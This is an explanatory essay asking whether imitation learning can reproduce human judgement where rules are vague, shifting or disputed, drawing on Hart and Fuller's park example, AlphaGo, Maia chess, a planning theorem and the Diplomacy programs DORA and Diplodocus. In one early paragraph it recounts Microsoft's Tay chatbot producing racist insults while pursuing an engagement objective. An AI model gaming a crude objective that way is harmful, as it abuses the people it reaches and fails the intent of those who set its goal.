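# Can Imitation Learning Reproduce Human Judgement Where Rules Are Unclear, Changing or Disputed?

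## Two ways to train a decision-maker, and what makes a domain loosely specified

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded decisions, usually ones made by people. Engineers have used it to steer cars, move robot arms, suggest medical treatments and produce text. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for how well each one turned out, and shifts towards those that scored higher. Which method suits a task depends largely on whether anyone can define that score. This is easy in Go, where one player wins. Most decisions made by officials, editors and neighbours have no such score, so copying people is the obvious thing to try. It is less clear how much of their judgement the program can reproduce. Judgement here means deciding a case that the stated rules do not settle, in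 a way that the decider can defend with reasons.

### A Go program and a park warden's program

Suppose one program plays Go and another answers requests to the warden of a city park, such as whether someone may ride a scooter to work along the lake or bring a van for a wedding. Each program is a policy, meaning a rule (now usually a trained neural network) that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. For Go, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. For the park, the situation is the request plus anything else the office has on file, and the actions are "allow" and "refuse".

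The Go program has a score (also called a reward), a number that measures how good an outcome is. For chess, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its program AlphaZero a score of minus one for a loss, zero for a draw and plus one for a win, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). With a score and exact rules, a program can search, which means choosing an action by working out what may follow from each option and scoring the results. It can also improve without human examples through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to nil without studying any human games.

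The warden's program cannot be trained the same way. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all these results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A park cannot be simulated that well. To search, the program would have to predict how many riders will follow the first scooter onto the lake path and whether one of them will hit a child. Even if it could, it would still need to score the result, weighing quiet against access, and today's rider against the rider the warden turned away last week. A crude score, such as complaints per month, is easy to find, but a program that pursues it can behave very badly. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter. By his account, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, and Tay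 was offline again in less than a day.

The park office does have a file of past requests, each with the warden's answer. Each entry is a demonstration, which is a recorded human decision together with its situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, motivate imitation learning by noting that in many domains it is simple to demonstrate the desired behaviour and hard to design a reward that would produce it.

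### What behaviour cloning rewards

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the human's action from the recorded situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning applied to decisions that follow one another. Training adjusts the policy, written π, to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

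average over all demonstrations of −log π(human action | situation)

The term inside the logarithm is the probability the policy gave to what the person did. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the policy gave the warden's actual answer a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The loss is therefore low when the policy gives high probability to what the person did, and highest when the policy is confidently wrong.

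Now suppose the file holds ten requests that look identical on paper, and the warden allowed seven. A policy that gives "allow" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39 on these requests. A policy that gives it 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest any policy can reach. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often people chose each action. It doesn't depend on what happened afterwards or on the stakes, so an ambulance at the gate counts as much as a child's tricycle.

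Oddly, this indifference to outcomes is also the best theoretical argument for the method. Foster and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do. Applied to the park, it needs a warden who always gives the same answer to the same request, a set of candidate policies that includes the warden's own, and new requests that arrive in the same way as the old ones did. Then, for a score that runs from 0 to R, the copy's expected shortfall against the warden is at most

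8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations (treating each request as a separate episode), |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, a score between 0 and 1, and δ at 5 per cent, 10,000 filed decisions hold the shortfall to 0.014. (No real network comes from a list of a million, so the figure is only an illustration.)

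The bound holds for any score, including one that nobody has managed to write down, as in the park office's case. But it only compares the copy with the warden. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, and if the warden is careless, the copy will be too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis similarly write that researchers in the field do not generally intend a copy to outperform its expert, although some methods try to correct for poor demonstrations.

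### Vehicles in the park

Even if a park has a written rule, the rule may not make up for the missing score. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate rules. He called the debatable cases around this core the penumbra. They share some features with the standard instance and lack others, and people cannot settle them by deduction alone. Before anyone can deduce that a rule against vehicles bars roller skates, someone has to decide that roller skates count as vehicles under that rule and take responsibility for the consequences.

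Hart did not want readers to make too much of the penumbra. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the American legal realists, many of whom, he thought, had focused on difficult appeal cases and so underestimated how much of the law is routine. A warden's file probably also contains a disproportionate share of hard cases, since few people write in to ask about clear ones, such as whether they may drive across the lawn.

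An activity is loosely specified when its standards are unclear, changing or disputed, so that no program can compute the right answer. These are separate problems, and each can occur without the others in the park example.

The standard is unclear for an electric scooter, which has wheels and a motor and carries a person, but also folds up and fits under one arm. A warden may not know whether the rule covers it, even when nobody disputes the answer, and reading the rule more closely will not help if the people who wrote it never considered such a thing. Hart expected cases of this kind because people keep inventing variants of familiar things.

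Suppose next that the council had its wardens refuse scooters for years and then, last spring, told them to let scooters in, perhaps without changing the wording of the rule. Today's answer is clear, but most of the file reflects the old standard. If the file holds 900 refusals and 100 permissions, and the recorded situation leaves out the date, the policy with the lowest loss gives "allow" a probability of 0.1.

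Hart's critic Lon Fuller gives the disputed case in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens consider the memorial an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so the dispute does not come from vagueness in the word, and each side may be sure of its answer.

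Fuller meant the truck as an attack on Hart's idea of a core. He thought nobody can apply a rule, even to easy cases, without some grasp of its purpose. A noisy car must stay out whether the purpose is quiet or pedestrian safety, so the word "vehicle" only seems to settle the case. If Hart is right, a policy that has learned ordinary usage will get the easy cases right, but if Fuller is right, even the easy answers in the file depend on a purpose that the file may not mention.

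People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a standard is disputed. David Turner built a small online game around Hart's rule to illustrate how hard it is to agree on policies for things like moderation and spam, according to vincebowdren (2024) in *No Vehicles In The Park*, a MetaFilter forum post. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, quotes a popular reply from a player who found every answer crystal clear and thought that police cars and ambulances on duty obviously need not obey the sign. Yet *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how language models handle ambiguous terms, uses the ambulance as its example of a hard case for the courts. One comment is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that a case can feel settled to one reader and open to another.

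### Predicting a decision and deciding well

A copied policy can be judged by how well it predicts what a person would decide or by how well it decides. The difference is clear in Go, where a program that predicts a weak player's every move will play exactly as weakly. In the park example, there is no score to show which decisions are good, so accurate prediction is easily mistaken for good judgement.

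The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London predicted the selection panel's gradings accurately but did not make good decisions. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe the case in *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, analysed how his colleagues chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to do the first sift. The school hoped that it would save work and remove inconsistencies. By 1979, after a series of modifications, its scores had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

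The application form did not record race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. It stresses that the program reflected existing bias and did not add any. In *St Georges Medical School*, a minister told the UK Parliament that the school had accepted the finding and revised its procedures.

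Franglen wrote the program by hand, so the case does not test behaviour cloning as a technique. But he was aiming for the same target, agreement with the people who had been making the decisions. More agreement would not have helped, because at a correlation of 100 per cent the program would have reproduced all of the panel's discrimination.

A policy that matches every past decision on file may also fail to predict how the person would decide new cases. Course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) describe an objection to Hart in which all past cases involved things that run on land, have four wheels and can carry a person. A judge who used those features to define a vehicle would agree with every past case, but would let helicopters land in the park and ban wheelchairs. Hardly any warden would decide that way. A policy with this flaw would make bad decisions and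 bad predictions, and only new cases would reveal it.

Hart thought that a case could be decided well or badly even when the rules do not settle it, and that prediction is therefore not the only standard. In his view, an argument that an aeroplane is not a vehicle under the rule can be sound without being logically conclusive, and its soundness depends on some idea of what the law ought to be. People can also often recognise a bad decision without a full theory of good ones, as when they saw that a surname should not count in admissions.

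*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using formally verified law to train legal AI, considers a modest version of this idea, in which even open-ended legal questions have some requirements that a program could check. For example, a court that balances constitutional rights must discuss all the rights affected. In the park example, the equivalent might be that any refusal to a wheelchair user must address access. Such checks rule out some bad decisions but do not identify the best of those that remain.

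In some tasks the two standards are nearly the same. Judges often have to decide how ordinary readers would understand a contested word, and predicting their reading well is a large part of deciding well. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes judges who have tried language models for this, including Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Proponents expect such systems to approximate the majority's reading better than a judge with a dictionary can, while critics doubt their reliability.

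### Why language models are only indirect evidence

ChatGPT and the other language models in current use learn only partly by imitation. Imitation comes first, in pretraining, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the model learns to predict what the human writer put there. Foster and colleagues point out that the logarithmic loss given above is the basis of this kind of language modelling. Developers then train the model further on human ratings and rewards, often using a reward model, which is a network trained on human ratings or comparisons to score new outputs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note a similar pattern outside chatbots, where engineers often use behaviour cloning to get a reasonable first policy and then fine-tune it by other means.

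Current language models are therefore trained by a mixture of methods, which limits what their performance can show about copying alone. If a chatbot gives a sensible answer about the scooter, the good sense may come from the text it copied, from raters who preferred balanced answers, or from rewards for working through a problem before answering. A foolish answer is just as hard to trace. Much of the copied text is also people writing about decisions, whereas a warden's file records the decisions themselves. Experiments on policies trained only on the cloning loss give direct evidence about imitation, and comparing one model before and after its later training comes close.

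## What search adds to copied moves in Go and chess

Go and chess allow some of the cleanest experiments on policies trained only to copy people. Both games have large archives of human moves and a score, so researchers can measure how well a program predicts human moves separately from how well it plays. They can also add search to a copied policy and see what changes.

### How a tree search picks a move

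A program that could follow every line of play to its end would play perfectly, but Go has far too many lines to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The paper's program, AlphaGo, uses two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can spend its time on the plausible ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop looking long before the end of the game.

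AlphaGo combines the two in a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree holds the lines of play examined so far and branches wherever the program has tried more than one move. The program grows it by running many simulations, each starting from the position on the board:

1. The policy network proposes moves, with a probability for each.
2. The program follows a path down the tree, choosing a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a position that it has not examined before.
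3. It values that position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game, which a much cruder policy played out from there to the end.
4. It sends the value back up the path, so that each move on the path carries the average of all the values found beyond it.
5. After the last simulation, it plays the move that it has tried most often.

At step 2 the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well so far and moves that it has hardly tried. In the version that AlphaGo's successor used, it takes the move with the highest total of

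Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the program has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves in that position together, and c is a constant that the engineers set.

Suppose a policy network copied from human games gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After 16 simulations, the program has tried A 12 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B 4 times, with an average value of 0.3 (on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win). If c is 1, the totals are 0.35 for A and 0.46 for B, so the next simulation tries B, the move that people play less often. If c is 5, the totals are 1.33 and 1.10, so it tries A. The constant therefore sets how much evidence the search needs before it departs from the moves people usually play.

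### Exact rules and an undisputed result

At step 2 the program must have the exact position that each move leads to. At steps 3 and 4 it must have values, and these come, in the end, from finished games with a known winner. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, list what someone would have to replace in order to apply AlphaGo Zero, the successor, to another game. The main items are perfect knowledge of the rules, which lets the program simulate any sequence of moves, and a scoring method that settles every finished game mechanically. (The others are the grid shape of the board and its symmetries.)

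Even in Go, the Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. The team therefore used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which can be applied mechanically, during search and self-play, and Chinese rules for matches.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) met a related difficulty in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Human Go players pass and agree on the result well before a simple count could settle it, and policies copied from them do the same. The researchers had to use KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to decide when a game was over and who had won. Competent players seldom disagree about such results, which is presumably why a program could do the counting without changing the game.

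### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo began as a behaviour clone. Silver and colleagues trained its policy network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human player's next move. It predicted 57.0 per cent of moves in positions held back from training, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best network from any other group. They then copied the network and improved the copy by self-play, making moves from games it won more probable and moves from games it lost less probable. This second stage used no further human games, only the rules and the result of each game. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the clone when neither used search.

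Inside the search, though, the clone was better at proposing moves than the improved network. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose among a range of promising moves, while training for wins concentrates on the single best one. But for valuing positions, a network trained on the improved network's games worked better than one trained on the clone's.

Human games were also poor direct training data for a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, and a network trained on complete human games memorised those results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had learned from and 0.37 on new ones. The team reduced the error on new positions to 0.234 by generating 30 million self-play games and training on one position from each. A program with rules and a score can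 generate as many scored examples as its computing time allows, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of human decisions.

With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version trained without human games, uses a single network to produce both move probabilities and a value, which estimates who will win. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move of self-play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone. Training therefore shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search found, and its value estimate towards the actual winner. The next round of search starts from a better network.

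This training is still partly imitation, because the part of the loss for moves has the same form as in behaviour cloning, with the search replacing the human expert. Unlike the expert, the search improves whenever the network does. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

Even this network got most of its final strength from searching during play. Silver and colleagues rated their programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, scored 3,055 when it simply played the network's most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which scored 3,144.

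Another of the team's programs, AlphaGo Master, used the same training algorithm but started from human games. It had an Elo rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. This suggests that starting from human games was unnecessary at best, but Master also kept some hand-designed inputs from earlier versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human games.

### Better predictions and weaker play

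To compare self-play with imitation directly, Silver and colleagues trained another network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from KGS. This network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in a separate collection of professional games. The self-play network predicted 49.0 per cent after three days of training, and a larger self-play network predicted 51.3 per cent after 40 days. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

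Although the copy was better at predicting the professionals' moves, the self-play network, which was trained on results, was more accurate about who would win their games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the author manuscript reverses this comparison, but its table of errors gives these figures.)

Part of the copy's weakness may come from its training data, since the KGS games were played by amateurs. But AlphaGo's clone also lost to a version of itself trained by self-play. A program trained without any human games still chose the professional's move about half the time, so the rules and the aim of winning are enough to recover a good deal of expert play. A park program trained without wardens' decisions would have no comparable aim to work from.

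### Why planning helps to predict planners

Jacob and colleagues tested whether a program must choose between resembling people and playing well, as these results suggest. They used Maia, a family of chess networks that other researchers had trained purely by imitation. Each network learned from roughly 10 million games to copy players in one narrow rating band on the website Lichess.

Networks that copy weak players seem able to outperform them, contrary to the usual expectation for imitation. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks appear to outplay the people they copy, provided they mostly choose their most probable moves, because combining many players averages away each one's peculiar mistakes. This advantage disappears among stronger players. From one rating band to the next, the networks improve much less than the players do, and the network trained on players rated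 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of points weaker than they are. The exception is bullet chess, where players have very little time to plan and must rely on intuition.

Jacob and colleagues then gave each network a small tree search of 50 simulations, guided by the network's probabilities and values. They did the same for a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human move, and what share of 1,000 games each network won with search against the same network without it (counting a draw as half a win). The chess figures are for the 1900 network.

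| Setting | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: games won | Go: human moves predicted | Go: games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| Search, c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| Search, c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| Search, c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Search, c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| Search, c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

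The searching program predicts human moves best when c is 2, and at that setting it also wins about 88 per cent of its games. When c is 1, it wins more than 90 per cent and still predicts human moves better than the copy alone does. It doesn't start to trade resemblance to human play for strength until c is lowered to 0.5. The gains in prediction are small, about one percentage point in chess and less in Go, but the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points.

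Search also lowered the behaviour-cloning loss, which the copies were trained to minimise, from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. It did so without any additional human games.

Search probably helps because the human players were searching too. Suppose a chess player gives up her queen because she has seen that it forces checkmate three moves later. A cloned network has to predict her move in one pass, so it must guess the result of her calculation from the look of the board. In most positions that look like this one, giving up the queen loses, so the network gives her move a low probability. A search that follows the line to checkmate raises that probability.

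If this is right, search should improve predictions most for players who plan most, and it does. The largest gain was 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. The gain was also larger in slower games, rising for the 1900 group from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 (with a standard error of about 0.6) in 15-minute games with 15 extra seconds per move. Each network also gained more from search when predicting players stronger than the ones it had copied.

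None of this is direct evidence of what the players were thinking, and a larger cloned network might gain some of the same improvement without search. Jacob and colleagues also did not test their programs against people. Their claim that search would bring the 1900 copy closer to real 1900 players is based on the wins of the copy with search against the copy without it.

Search alone does not make a program resemble people. KataGo, which learns by self-play, matched the professionals' moves only 35 to 43 per cent of the time, depending on the version. The copied policy has to stay in the search as an anchor policy, which the search may leave only when the values give it enough reason. (In chess and Go the constant c does this indirectly. For the board game Diplomacy the same researchers wrote the penalty for leaving the anchor out as an explicit formula.)

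### A strong copy that does not search

Copying can produce strong chess play. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network of 270 million parameters that picks its moves without lookahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess.

Ruoss and colleagues trained the network to predict evaluations by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, rather than the moves that people chose. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. In play, the network takes the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

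Maia's training data were poorer in two ways. The people it copied were much weaker than Stockfish, and the record contains only the move each of them played, not how good the alternatives were. The record looks the same whether a player rejected a move because it loses at once or because it is slightly worse. At least part of the weakness of Maia's copies at the higher ratings therefore comes from the data rather than from learning from examples.

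This case still depends on search, but the search took place before training instead of during play. Stockfish searched to produce its estimates, using the exact rules and the final result. The network remained weaker than Stockfish. For the same approach, the park office would need a file in which someone far wiser than any warden had graded both possible answers to every request, and presumably no such person exists.

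### Why a planner's advantage depends on scoring outcomes

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) clarifies the role of the score with a robot that predicts the visual result of an action before carrying it out, then picks the action with the best predicted result. The paper compares it with robots trained by imitation, which tend to reach for where an object stood during training even after someone has moved it. It also includes a theorem about when planning should beat imitation.

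The theorem concerns a set of tasks that share the same world but differ in what counts as success. Suppose the park office runs a nature reserve, a playground and an events ground. A van has the same effect on wet grass in all three, but a good decision in one may be a bad one in another. The imitator sees what the expert did in each task but never sees a score. The planner explores for itself without seeing any expert decisions, learns what actions lead to, and can score the outcome for any task.

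Under these conditions, the planner's shortfall against the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of training episodes, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, Zhang and colleagues construct a family of tasks on which its average shortfall is at least

(H/e) · (1 − 1/A) · min{1, (S − 1) / (K/C + 1)}

where H is the number of steps in an episode (each worth up to one point), e is about 2.72, A is the number of actions, S is the number of situations and C is the number of tasks. Take single decisions with two possible answers, 101 kinds of request and 10,000 filed decisions, divided equally among the parks. With 10 parks, the bound is 0.018. With 100 parks it is 0.18, where tossing a coin would give a shortfall of 0.5. Each park now has only 100 decisions on file for 101 kinds of request, and a decision about one park reveals nothing about the others.

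The construction is deliberately harsh, since real parks have much in common. Zhang and colleagues also point out that imitation works better when there are few tasks. Planning needs less data only once the number of tasks is large compared with H⁴ · S · A divided by the acceptable shortfall. If the office accepts a shortfall of 0.1, that quantity is around 2,000 parks, ignoring constant factors.

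Unlike the imitator, the planner has a model of what actions lead to and can score the results. Zhang and colleagues show that only the ability to score matters in this proof. No action ever changes the situation in their constructed tasks, so even a perfect model of the world would not help the imitator. But if the planner has to learn what counts as success separately for each task, from samples, it has the same shortfall as the imitator. They therefore warn against reading the theorem as showing that planning beats behaviour cloning when both see the same information.

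They also prove that planning can still do better when neither learner is given the scores in advance. In that case the planner receives noisy samples of the score, and the tasks are related in a known mathematical way, so it can infer a scoring rule that carries over to new tasks. It still needs scored outcomes to learn from. On the robot, a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) scores predicted images by whether they show that the robot has, say, grasped a mug, which people rarely disagree about.

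Suppose the park warden's program has a perfect simulator, which predicts that allowing scooters on the lake path will bring 40 more commuters a day and two more injuries a year. One councillor thinks avoiding one injury a year is worth giving up 10 daily commuters, so the change scores 40 − 20 = 20 and she supports it. Another thinks it is worth giving up 30, so the change scores 40 − 60 = −20 and he opposes it. The two councillors can run the same search on the same simulator and get opposite decisions, and more simulations will not resolve their disagreement.

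A simulator would still help with parts of the job where people agree on what a bad result is, such as predicting whether a wedding van will sink into the lawn. By analogy with the chess results, looking ahead might also help a program predict a warden who looks ahead herself, such as one who refuses the first van because she expects 20 more. Maia's search, however, could use values learned from the results of finished games. A program for the park would need to know how the warden values each outcome, but her file records only whether she said yes or no.

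## When winning depends on other people's conventions: Diplomacy

In chess and Go, a program can play quite unlike a person and still beat one. The board game Diplomacy also has exact rules and an undisputed result, but a player can hardly win without help from rivals. To get that help from people, a program must send and read signals they understand, and playing only against itself doesn't train it to do that.

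### Seven players who cannot talk

Diplomacy has seven players, each running a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and as many military units, and anyone who gains control of 18 centres wins. Each turn, players write one order for each of their units, and all orders are revealed at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry another unit across water, or support another unit. A unit needs support to push out another, and players may support anyone's units.

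In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns. The "no-press" version forbids this, so they can communicate only through their orders. A player who wants an alliance might support a neighbour's unit and see whether the neighbour returns the favour.

Many games end in a draw. A common scoring system then gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centres, they score about 59, 33 and 8 per cent. The seven players' scores always add up to 100 per cent, so the average is 14.3 per cent.

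### Where the guarantee for self-play ends

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play suits such games. A sound self-play method converges on a minimax equilibrium, which in a balanced game is a policy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so the program does not need to know how people play.

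The scores in Diplomacy also add up to a fixed total, but with seven players, two can gain together at the expense of the rest. Once players can benefit from cooperating, the guarantee no longer holds, and Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even unlimited computing power would not restore it. There may be many workable conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few. Their clearest example is that programs that learned to talk by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

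Jacob and colleagues give an everyday example, which they credit to Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. A self-driving car at a four-way stop has to follow the human drivers' convention, even if it learned a different one in self-play. Suppose two cars arrive together on crossing roads, and they score 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 if both go or both wait. If both follow the rule "the car on the right goes first", they score 1 every time. The same is true of "the car on the north–south road goes first", so self-play could settle on either rule. If the program has learned the north–south rule and the local drivers use the right-hand rule, the two rules agree in half of their meetings and both cars go or both wait in the other half, for an average score of 0.5. More self-play will not reveal the problem, because the program already has a perfect score against its copies.

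In 2021, Bakhtin and three co-authors built DORA, a Diplomacy program that learned without human data, entirely by self-play from a random start. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did very well against copies of itself but poorly against any other opponents. The team also found that two such programs, trained separately and equally well, could each perform very poorly when playing among copies of the other.

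### Staying close to an anchor policy

Jacob and colleagues proposed to let a program search for a high score while penalising it for leaving an anchor policy, written τ, which they had cloned from human games. The program looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where u(π) is the expected score and λ is a number, zero or greater, that sets the strength of the penalty. (Developers of language models use the same penalty when they train a model against a reward model.)

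KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

For each action a, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under π to its probability under τ. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the action's probability under π. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If people follow one of two conventions 90 per cent of the time and the program follows the other 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.76. If the program ever takes an action that has zero probability under τ, the divergence is infinite.

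A short derivation gives the best policy. Let Q(a) be the expected score of action a, so that u(π) is the sum of π(a) · Q(a). Adding a tiny amount of probability to an action changes the whole quantity at a rate of

Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every action, or the program could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

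π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to one.

Suppose people follow convention A 90 per cent of the time and convention B 10 per cent of the time, and the program estimates a score of 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. When λ is 1, the program chooses A about 89 per cent of the time, almost as often as people do. It chooses A about 77 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, and only about 0.04 per cent of the time when λ is 0.01. In effect, people's nine-to-one preference for A adds about 2.2λ to A's score. The program chooses A and B equally often when λ is about 0.046.

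The formula helps only if the Q values are right, and they depend on what the other players will do. If Q is calculated on the assumption that the other drivers at the four-way stop are copies of the program, the north–south rule will get a high Q. So the search has to apply the anchor to the other players too.

### How Diplodocus chooses its orders

Bakhtin and colleagues developed this method into a program called Diplodocus. On each turn it looks one move ahead:

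1. A policy network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players.
2. The program draws a value of λ for each player at random, between 0.0001 and 0.1, and uses the anchored formula to work out how that player would choose. (In early rounds it uses a softened version of the formula.)
3. It samples a set of orders for everyone, and a value network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program uses these estimates to update the average score of each option.
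4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. On the opening turn it uses 0.01, so that its first moves look more like human ones.

The random λ represents the program's uncertainty about the people it is playing. Players with a higher λ rely more on habit and less on calculation. When λ is 0.0001, a nine-to-one human preference adds only about 0.0002 points to the score, so the anchor has little effect on which of the proposed orders Diplodocus chooses. During play, the human data serve mainly to predict what the other six players will do.

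The program uses the same search throughout self-play training, so its value network learns what positions are worth when reasonably competent, human-like players continue from them. Of its two versions, Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1, which kept it closer to human play.

### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which. The organisers paid them by the hour to remove a motive for collusion.

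The field included the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best response to a policy cloned from human play by training against six opponents that followed that policy. In a separate test, the researchers played their programs against a fixed set of other programs. The table shows average scores, each with one standard error. The ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

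| Program | Score against people | Rank | Score against other programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |
| Older pure imitation program | – | – | 6% ± 1 |

Each program played only 50 games against people, so the margins are wide. The gap of 14 points between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error. The gap of four points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that the results do not prove Diplodocus better than the best people. The person ranked second averaged 25 per cent over 13 games, and two others averaged more than Diplodocus but played only one or two games. (For about the first 80 games, the contractor running the tournament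 also tended to end play too early.)

The test against other programs has narrower margins of error but favours Diplodocus more. All eight programs in the fixed set relied on human play in some way, and five used Diplodocus's own search algorithm. The 6 per cent for pure imitation also understates what copying can do, because that program came from another team's 2020 work and used an older network.

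Another comparison shows that the anchor to human play has to stay in place during training. The researchers started a version of DORA from networks trained on human games, then let it improve by ordinary self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. It scored 15 per cent against the other programs, hardly better than DORA itself. It also became worse at predicting human orders as training went on, whereas Diplodocus-High became much stronger and still predicted them well.

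Three expert players then reviewed games from each program without knowing which was which. Their comments on DORA fit the idea that it had learned the wrong conventions. One wrote that it misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for vindictiveness. Another said that it attacked too many players at once, without considering that they would turn against it. BRBot instead offered support to nearly everyone, and one expert thought this gave the other players no information about whom it wanted as an ally.

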